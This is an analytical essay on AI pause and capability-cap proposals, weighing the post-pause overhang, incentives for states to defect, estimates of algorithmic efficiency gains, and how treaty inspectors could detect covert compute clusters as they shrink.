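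| Length of pause | Climb afterwards | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

In this calculation, developers never fully catch up, so even a pause that ends abruptly delays progress. But after a five-year pause, they make 18 months' worth of progress in one month. The calculation leaves out the lost practice that AI Impacts describes, which would slow catching up, and better algorithms, which would speed it up.

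### Does a faster climb leave less time for safety?

Whether a pause backfires depends on what safety researchers can learn from weaker models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, and that earlier safety research still protects later models. Under those assumptions, a pause makes each later step safer even if developers then advance quickly, though existing systems remain a risk during the pause.

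Belrose would reply that the months with strong AI models are the ones that matter. In the same model of the climb, researchers without a pause spend about 15.1 months with AI models below the halfway point and 2.9 months with AI models above it. A one-year pause at the bottom changes this to 21.1 and 2.1 months. Researchers gain six months with the weaker models and lose about three and a half weeks with the stronger ones, so they learn less overall only if they learn more than about seven and a half times as much in a month with the stronger models as in a month with the weaker ones.

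For a five-year pause, the ratio would have to be about 17. It could be that high, because the fourth and fifth years spent studying the same models would probably teach researchers much less than the first. Bostrom's late pause avoids the problem by giving researchers extra time with the strong models.

### What a pause does to investment

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 forum essay, objects that people use the overhang to support four different claims: that a pause would do more harm than good, that it would help less than it seems to, that campaigning for one is bad publicity, and that the effort would be better spent on something else. A small jump might make a pause less useful without making it harmful. To show that a pause is harmful, one has to show that the harm from the jump outweighs the benefit of the delay.

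The essay's main reply is that a pause would also slow all the work that makes the jump possible. Companies would invest less in designing chips, building factories and doing research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of that work has to happen in order, so developers couldn't do it all at once when the pause ended. If progress near the dangerous level would take a couple of years anyway, safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

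This reply partly answers Belrose's figures. The 16-fold gain in ten years is four doublings, but Gan notes that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which would be 20 doublings in ten years. Most of the difference must come from developers spending more, and they would have less reason to do so if they couldn't train larger models.

The investment reply works less well for a generous cap. One commenter objected that if governments paused only the largest training runs, about 90 per cent of the problem would remain, since existing models are already valuable enough to fund more chips and research. A cap at the level of top human experts would likewise leave an enormous market for AI. A strict halt of the kind MIRI proposes would destroy much of that market, so the reply is strongest for the strictest caps, which require the most from governments.

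Letting AI advance also builds up hardware. Another commenter pointed out that AI progress has greatly accelerated chip production and led companies to build and restart nuclear power plants. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly argues against waiting because AI hardware gets harder to track as it spreads. A cap that starts late therefore starts with more chips in the world and leaves less time to catch cheating. This counts against Bostrom's advice to pause late, unless the pause is short enough to end before cheating becomes a serious problem.

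### Looking for jumps in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, there should be examples in the history of other technologies. One researcher looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies. An example had to show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The researcher also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

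The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and apart from a record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them after about 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend. Progress then stopped again.

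Optical fibre looks like a better match on a graph, since its performance stalled and then returned to trend, but the stall had a technical cause. One generation of cables needed three improvements at once, where earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Neither case shows what happens when governments stop a technology and later release it.

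Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is closer to a policy pause. Industry overall became more productive during those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended. The researcher couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. A reader suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s, which a treaty had limited, as another example, but the available figures were too unreliable to settle the matter.

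The researcher concluded that jumps after pauses are at least uncommon and suggested several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists, for example, stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and later resumed them under stricter rules than before. Investors and skilled workers also move to other fields, and the workers may be slow to return. If the paused technology accounted for much of the demand for its most important input, progress in that input slows too.

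This is decent evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, but weaker evidence about a generous AI cap. Racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record stood still. Chips would also keep improving under a generous cap, though for a different reason, because revenue from permitted AI would fund their development. The one example of a jump is therefore the case most like a generous cap in that the underlying technology kept improving during the pause.

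The search also has almost no bearing on the defection argument, because it measured how quickly a technology advanced after a pause rather than how strongly anyone was tempted to cheat during it.

### Where the two arguments differ

| | Pause-overhang argument | Defection argument |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm comes | After the cap ends | While the cap is in force |
| Who uses the overhang | Every developer, legally | A party that cheats |
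| If the parties lift the cap gradually | The jump is much smaller | The temptation remains during the lifting |
| If the cap is permanent | There is no jump while it holds | The temptation lasts longest |
| If chips and algorithms stop improving | The jump stops growing | The temptation stops growing |

A gradual lifting needs enforcement as much as the original cap did. In Gan's model, a developer can follow its old path of progress after a pause while using a smaller share of its compute for research. After a one-year pause, it needs an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its stock of chips has quadrupled. Gan uses this to free compute for safety work, but the same approach would also end a cap in an orderly way, with AI improving no faster than it would have without one.

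After five years, the share of compute permitted for research would be about one part in 2,000. A country that secretly used 1 per cent of its compute for research would then have about 20 times the permitted amount and would advance about four and a half times as fast. Inspectors would have to detect that 1 per cent while legal research was also under way. So an agreed schedule for lifting the cap prevents the jump only if the parties keep to it, and the overhang gives each of them a reason to break it.

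A permanent cap has no planned end, but it has to survive every year. Suppose the chance of a successful breach in year t is p_t. The chance that the cap survives n years is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* points out that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, which means they have to keep falling fast enough. The post predicts that the risks will stay level or rise as the world's compute grows and more groups become able to build dangerous AI.

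Lasting for ever is a very demanding standard, though. If the cap is meant to give safety researchers 40 years, a constant 1 per cent yearly risk of failure leaves a 67 per cent chance that it lasts that long. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and grows by a tenth each year, the chance is below 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether the overhang keeps raising the risk.

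MIRI's combined limits on compute and research would answer both arguments if they worked, because there would be little overhang to release when the cap ended and a cheat would gain little by waiting.

### How cheating leads to a jump

AI Impacts argues that an overhang doesn't matter if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it, since developers then couldn't use it. This is correct under those conditions, but a growing overhang makes the limit less stable, so we can't dismiss the overhang by assuming stability.

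Belrose argues that if some countries stay outside a pause and begin to catch up, governments inside it will come under pressure to lift it as soon as possible, which makes a gradual lifting unlikely. AI Impacts lists other ways a ceiling could disappear suddenly: it might expire, a court might strike it down, or a rival's success might frighten a government into repealing it, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the United States in 1957.

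Among signatories, the threat that deters cheating can also end the cap abruptly. If one country cheats and another responds by restarting its own programme, as in Gan's game, neither keeps to the cap and both race with all the chips they have accumulated. The "dry tinder" criticism of Plan A is about this kind of breakdown.

Time makes this worse in two ways. Suppose two countries reach year five of a pause under Gan's assumptions. Either could make the full climb in about a month if it used its research resources openly. If they lifted the pause, the jump would take only that long, and if one country broke out at full scale, the other would have roughly a month to respond. A sudden failure of the cap is therefore most likely when it would do the most damage.

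A smaller breach need not cause an immediate jump in capabilities. If a covert project has only a few thousand chips, its rivals may have time to shut it down and preserve the agreement. A breach leads to a race only if governments decide that the cap is finished, and they might repair it instead.

### Can someone accept one argument and reject the other?

Someone can accept the defection argument without believing that capabilities would jump after an agreed lifting. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* contains a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who thinks nobody could regulate AI training for more than three or four years without a defection, because secret AI is useful to its owner immediately, whereas weapons of mass destruction are useful mainly when others know about them. Antra also thinks politics would make it almost impossible to lift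 a pause, so this case for defection doesn't depend on what would happen if governments lifted one.

Someone might also hold the opposite position, trusting inspectors to find any serious breach but expecting the parties to let the cap expire on a fixed date with no plan for what comes next. Capabilities would then jump even though nobody had cheated. Such a person should care most about how the agreement ends, while someone who fears only defection should care more about inspections and the growth of chips.

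However, some reasons for rejecting the pause-overhang argument also cast doubt on the defection argument. If developers could only resume at the old pace after a pause, a defector would face the same limit, and waiting would not shorten its breakout time. If a pause stopped chips and algorithms from improving, neither the jump in capabilities after the pause nor the temptation to defect would grow.

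With partial catch-up, as in the table above, developers released from a pause after two years are still a year behind where they would have been, which is a good reply to the claim that a pause achieves nothing. Yet they complete the climb in about a third of the original time. That can be enough for a defector, which doesn't have to reach the level of a world that never paused to get ahead of rivals that are still paused.

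## How fast the compute needed for a breach falls

The views described so far differ partly because they rely on different guesses about the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have estimated both threefold and twentyfold gains from data on real models, and a cap would last much longer at the lower rate. But those models came from companies that were competing with each other and spending more every year, and a cap would change those conditions.

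### The measured rates

The most frequently quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models to separate the gains from better methods from the gains from more compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year.

Ho has since become less sure of the figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, recalculated with newer data. The statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. More compute and better methods also tended to come together, so it is hard to tell from the data which produced the gains.

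Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. They therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A model with capability C is expected to score

σ(α(C − D))

on a test of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α describes how widely the difficulty of the test's questions varies. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

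To get from capability to efficiency, they assume that C = k ln F + b. Here F is the training compute, k is the capability a developer gains by using more of it, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

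exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Small errors in k change this result a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold one. Across the three families, results range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

Estimates from 2026 still disagree. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and arrives at 2.5-fold. It relies mostly on the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. With the effect of better hardware removed, that cost fell about 3.2-fold a year.

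| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's original estimate, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Reviews of the field also give wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly fall at twofold to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts it at threefold to 60-fold.

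The highest rates are hard to explain by changes in model design alone. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs have a lot in common. Ho thinks that better training data explains part of the gap, and that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

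### Cheaper chips and more of them

Better hardware makes each FLOP cheaper but doesn't change how many a dangerous system needs. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Multiplying these rates shows total computing power growing nearly fourfold a year, close to the growth in the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of those runs at fivefold a year.

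How much a covert project gains from hardware growth depends on where it gets its chips. If it hid them before the agreement began and can't get more, it gains nothing. A project with a fixed yearly budget and a secret supplier can buy 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before (the lower figure is an estimate for chips used in pretraining). The hidden computing power of a government that could always divert the same fraction of its country's chips would grow far faster. At nearly fourfold a year, it would grow about 700-fold in five years, compared with about eightfold for the fixed-budget project at the higher rate.

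Inspectors who can track new chips remove most of the hardware advantage, even if they never find the old ones, but they can't do the same for algorithms.

### Gains that depend on scale

Ho's 2024 estimate implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced these gains. They trained small models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

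Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM (the standard design before the transformer) to a modern transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for changes outside the experiments, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

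They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. But a modern transformer and an early one improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the many refinements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 training budgets and account for a 3,360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling (a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data) a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved just twentyfold over a decade, less than hardware did.

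Small runs can limit what a covert project gains from new algorithms, but the compute saved by a method like the transformer depends on how capable a system the project wants to build. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. A developer in 2017 who wanted a 2023-level model would have got the larger saving as soon as the transformer appeared. A covert project aiming far beyond a cap is in a similar position, and another invention of this kind could greatly reduce the compute it needs.

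The finding is more reassuring about the years between such inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. These models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. But they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so by that comparison the yearly improvement is zero. Much of the apparent steady progress in algorithms may come from developers training larger models with the same few ideas. A covert project already has the transformer, so it wouldn't get that gain again by waiting another year.

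The evidence for this is thin at the large scales that matter most. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to budgets at least 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out post-training and everything after 2023. Scale cannot explain every gain, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Ho estimates a twofold to fivefold improvement each year.

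Better data is a likely reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Over the six years, better text alone made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes alone made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient, which is a factor of 1.57 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that rate is roughly half the usual estimate, or a little less.

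Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so their estimate is probably the best available measurement of what a small project gains from public research. It is probably too low for a project big enough to break a cap, because they didn't test synthetic data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or any post-training, and their runs were too small to benefit from some of the newer methods. However, they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text.

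### Does a cap slow the research that erodes it?

If new methods come from experiments, and experiments need compute, a cap might partly protect itself by slowing the search for new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested how strong this protection is. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models for the original paper and noted how powerful the hardware was.

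Some important innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which supervision of a training run would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. Nine of the 36 innovations needed fast hardware but very little computation. For example, developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across many chips, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s but hardly any training.

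Barnett then asked which innovations could still have been developed under a limit on researchers' compute. Limiting every researcher to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Losing half the innovations would still help a cap last longer. If all 36 had contributed equally, losing half would have cut annual efficiency growth from a factor of 3 to √3, or about 1.7, and any safety margin would have lasted twice as long. But the contributions were far from equal, and the count doesn't show whether the most valuable ideas fell above or below the limit.

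The count also leaves out much of the compute used in research. Barnett could include only published experiments, not the failed attempts before them or the larger runs that later confirmed that an idea works at scale. Those larger runs matter because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues also warn that researchers confined to small runs might overlook a method whose benefits appear only in large ones.

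The compute needed to develop an innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If this continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers with less compute would look for ideas that need less, and those ideas would be the most useful to a covert project.

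Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute grows half as fast, so does efficiency.

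If a cap froze experimental compute altogether, efficiency gains would go from a serious problem for the cap to a fairly manageable one. Taking β = 1 for simplicity, research would then add the same amount to efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. If efficiency was initially growing at a rate equivalent to tripling each year, it would reach about 6.5 times its original level after five years and 12 times after ten. If the tripling had continued, it would have reached 243 times its original level after five years and about 59,000 times after ten.

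The two papers differ partly because Barnett measures the compute that a single successful innovation needed, while Whitfill and colleagues measure all the compute that developers use for experiments, including the failures. Both could be right, since a discovery may need only a small experiment but come after many others that failed.

They also consider different restrictions. Barnett limits the compute each researcher can use, while Whitfill's model depends on total compute. In that model, a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't slow research if developers could still run as many small experiments as they liked. It might even speed up small-scale research by freeing chips that would have been used for huge runs. A capability cap that lets the world's supply of chips keep growing wouldn't trigger the slowdown.

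Whitfill and colleagues assume their main result more than they demonstrate it. Compute, research staff and capability have all grown quickly together, so the historical record fits several explanations. Their experiments show that, within two families of models, the length of task a model can complete rises smoothly with training compute. This supports one part of their argument, but doesn't show that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. They also leave out human and AI labour, and say their forecasts would stop applying if AI systems could drive progress without more compute.

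### When permitted systems do the research

By late 2026, leaving out labour had become harder to justify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person would need. Public models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A cap at the level of top human experts would permit all of these models and better ones.

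A longer time horizon doesn't by itself mean that a given capability takes less compute to reach, since developers have also been using more compute. Tadepalli attributes about 46 per cent of the earlier growth in time horizons to better software. More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

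Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up was smaller, about 1.4-fold, when METR included models from every developer. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the increase at about 2.5 to 3 times. The result depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If that share was s and overall progress speeds up by a factor of x, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of

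1 + (x − 1)/s.

With x = 2, a share of two-thirds gives 2.5 and a share of one-half gives 3.

Cotra doesn't convert this into a yearly fall in compute, but it can be calculated. If efficiency had been tripling every year, a growth rate 2.5 times as high would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, each year, and a rate three times as high would cut it by 3^3, or 27. With METR's estimate for all developers, the fall is about sixfold or sevenfold a year. These figures rest on several uncertain estimates, but they show that a modest change in the pace of AI progress can make a compute limit weaken much faster.

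The acceleration may not last, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that to keep overall progress at twice its old rate, AI might already have to make Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, and that this productivity multiple would have to keep rising. Under a capability cap, the permitted systems would eventually stop getting smarter, and any further increase in research would have to come from running more copies.

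Tadepalli's model helps show how much a cap would restrain this process. Tadepalli uses it to examine whether AI research can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the compute needed to run AI to fall quickly enough. Tadepalli measures the second condition by how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If this number is above one, each round of research raises efficiency by more than enough to sustain the next. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

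Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The simulations also leave out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, either of which could slow the process.

Tadepalli doesn't apply the model to a cap, but a cap would stop AI from taking over more of the research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, total research output can't exceed

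(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone, however cheap AI becomes. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about six times human output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent. The tasks left to people hold up the rest.

The level of the cap therefore affects how quickly it erodes. If the cap is well below human level, research still depends on enough human work to prevent runaway acceleration. That limit nearly disappears if the cap is at the level of the best human experts, because systems at that level could do almost any research task. Whether research then accelerated would depend mainly on efficiency, and Tadepalli's estimate of it is almost exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

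A shortage of compute could still slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strongest claims that more research labour achieves little without more compute. But Davidson finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and that progress would slow considerably if developers couldn't train larger models and benefit from methods that work only at scale. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That evidence comes from a company whose chip supply and training runs were still growing, and a strict compute cap would stop that growth.

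Automated research might help small projects in particular. Patel and Han report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said AI researchers could find many improvements in training data by training models on different text and comparing the results. In Patel and Han's experiments, small models also gained most from improvements in data. A cap on large runs would do little to stop this kind of work.

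### A range for a covert project

A covert project has to reach the cap and then exceed it. Reaching it may take little compute, because the project can train on the outputs of permitted systems. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from while using 3 per cent of the compute. Beyond the cap there are no permitted systems to learn from, so the very fast catch-up rates that MIRI measured are a poor guide to progress there.

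How fast the compute needed for a breach falls from there depends on what everyone else is allowed to do and how much of their work the project can obtain. Companies already keep their best methods secret. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. A project without spies or recruits inside the leading companies would miss some of their progress, though it would miss very little under Plan A, which would make all new research public.

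| Conditions under the cap | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute is frozen and AI may not do AI research | About 1.5× | 11 years |
| Open research continues at its historical pace | About 3× | 4 years |
| Permitted AI does the research and its results spread | 6× to 10× | 2 to 2.6 years |

These rates are judgements based on the evidence above, and the true rate could fall outside their range. The lowest is close to what Patel and Han measured in small runs, and it would probably decline further if research compute were frozen. The highest draws on METR's estimate for all developers and on Ho's best guess. For a cap at the level of top human experts that doesn't restrict chips or research, a rate between threefold and tenfold seems most likely in the early years, because AI already speeds up research and better systems would be legal.

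If the project can also buy new chips, its costs fall faster than the table shows. Computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, so the price of the same breach would fall about twofold a year in the slowest case and up to 15-fold in the fastest.

The compute needed for a breach is also unlikely to fall smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and long periods of small refinements separate inventions like it. Governments that plan for a steady threefold fall might see little change for several years and then a hundredfold fall within months.

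## Whether inspectors can still find a breach as it gets smaller

As the compute needed for a breach falls, the cluster required becomes cheaper and harder to find. In the illustrative example, a defector at the start of the agreement would need 79,000 H100s to finish the dangerous training run within a year. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, those chips would cost about $2.5 billion, and they would draw about 79 megawatts. After five years in which efficiency tripled annually, 330 chips would be enough, costing about $10 million and drawing a third of a megawatt. Thousands of companies and universities could then afford a breach that was once within reach only of governments and very large companies, so inspectors would have to watch many more suspects and look for smaller facilities.

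### Known, new and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any hardware that could be used to break the agreement. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping owners from using known chips for forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that nobody declared. For each task, they ask how small a violation can get before enforcement stops working.

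Inspectors can watch known chips with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matches. If they still can't tell what a facility is doing, they can cut its power. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because inspectors monitor every chip, a drop in the computing power needed for a breach doesn't by itself defeat inspection, though it makes enforcement more expensive.

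New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, so the tracking in MIRI's draft treaty, from factory to data centre, looks feasible. A defector who needed less computing power might eventually get enough chips from a secret factory, but the factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

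Hidden chips are the hardest of the three because inspectors don't know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement will fail here first as the requirement falls, and note that existing proposals focus more on controlling known chips.

That ranking seems right for a strict halt, but I'm less sure it holds for a generous cap. Under a halt, inspectors can leave doubtful hardware switched off. Under a cap at the level of top human experts, the same data centres would serve a great many customers, and governments wouldn't want to shut them down on suspicion alone.

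Inspectors would have to rely on something like the "compute accounting" described in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). A data centre records what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the data centre then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. If a country has declared a million H100-equivalents, a forbidden run that needs 79,000 of them for a year uses 7.9 per cent of their time that year. A run that needs 2,900 uses 0.29 per cent, and one that needs 330 uses 0.033 per cent. Unless the accounting becomes more exact every year, control over known chips will weaken too as forbidden runs need fewer of them.

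Tracking new chips also works less well today than it would under the proposed controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy only a few hundred H100s. A leak of that size hardly matters if a breach takes 79,000 H100s, but it is significant if a breach takes 330.

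A treaty with inspectors inside the factories should allow less evasion than American export controls do. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and they accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may cause trouble before technical limits do.

### What inspectors can see from outside

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building, so satellites can find most facilities like this. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible to satellites.

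Electricity records likewise become less useful as a breach gets smaller, because more sites use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about 0.1 megawatts.

At 1,000 visits a year, inspectors could inspect all the known data centres above 10 megawatts within 16 months, but 30,000 smaller ones would take 30 years. Inspectors could use electricity records to decide which buildings to visit, but a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million ordinary customers would produce 10,000 false alarms.

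The next table shows when clusters of different sizes could finish the example's run within a year, at three rates of algorithmic progress. The starting requirement is still the invented 10^27 FLOP, and the power figures are for H100s.

| Cluster | Power | Compute needed falls 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 11 months |
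| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 10.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 16.5 years | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |

At the tripling rate, the project takes less than two years to become too small for satellites to find reliably. This would happen sooner if the project could get newer chips that do more work per watt.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single piece of open research, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller facilities. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

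*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors combine images with visits to suspect sites, news reports, and documents from the suppliers of a data centre's many specialised components. Even with these methods, inspectors would still struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security.

Inspectors may learn more from people than from buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and governments have used both to verify earlier agreements. But smaller projects employ fewer people. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 87 per cent when 200 people know and 18 per cent when 20 do.

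### Counting chips instead of buildings

Sales records are as useful for small buildings as for large ones. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. But an inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified house only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large facilities.

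Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because satellites can usually find a facility with about 10,000 chips, a hundredth of that number.

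Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they can demand private records. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips because the supply chain is narrow, secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at making many separate data centres work as one.

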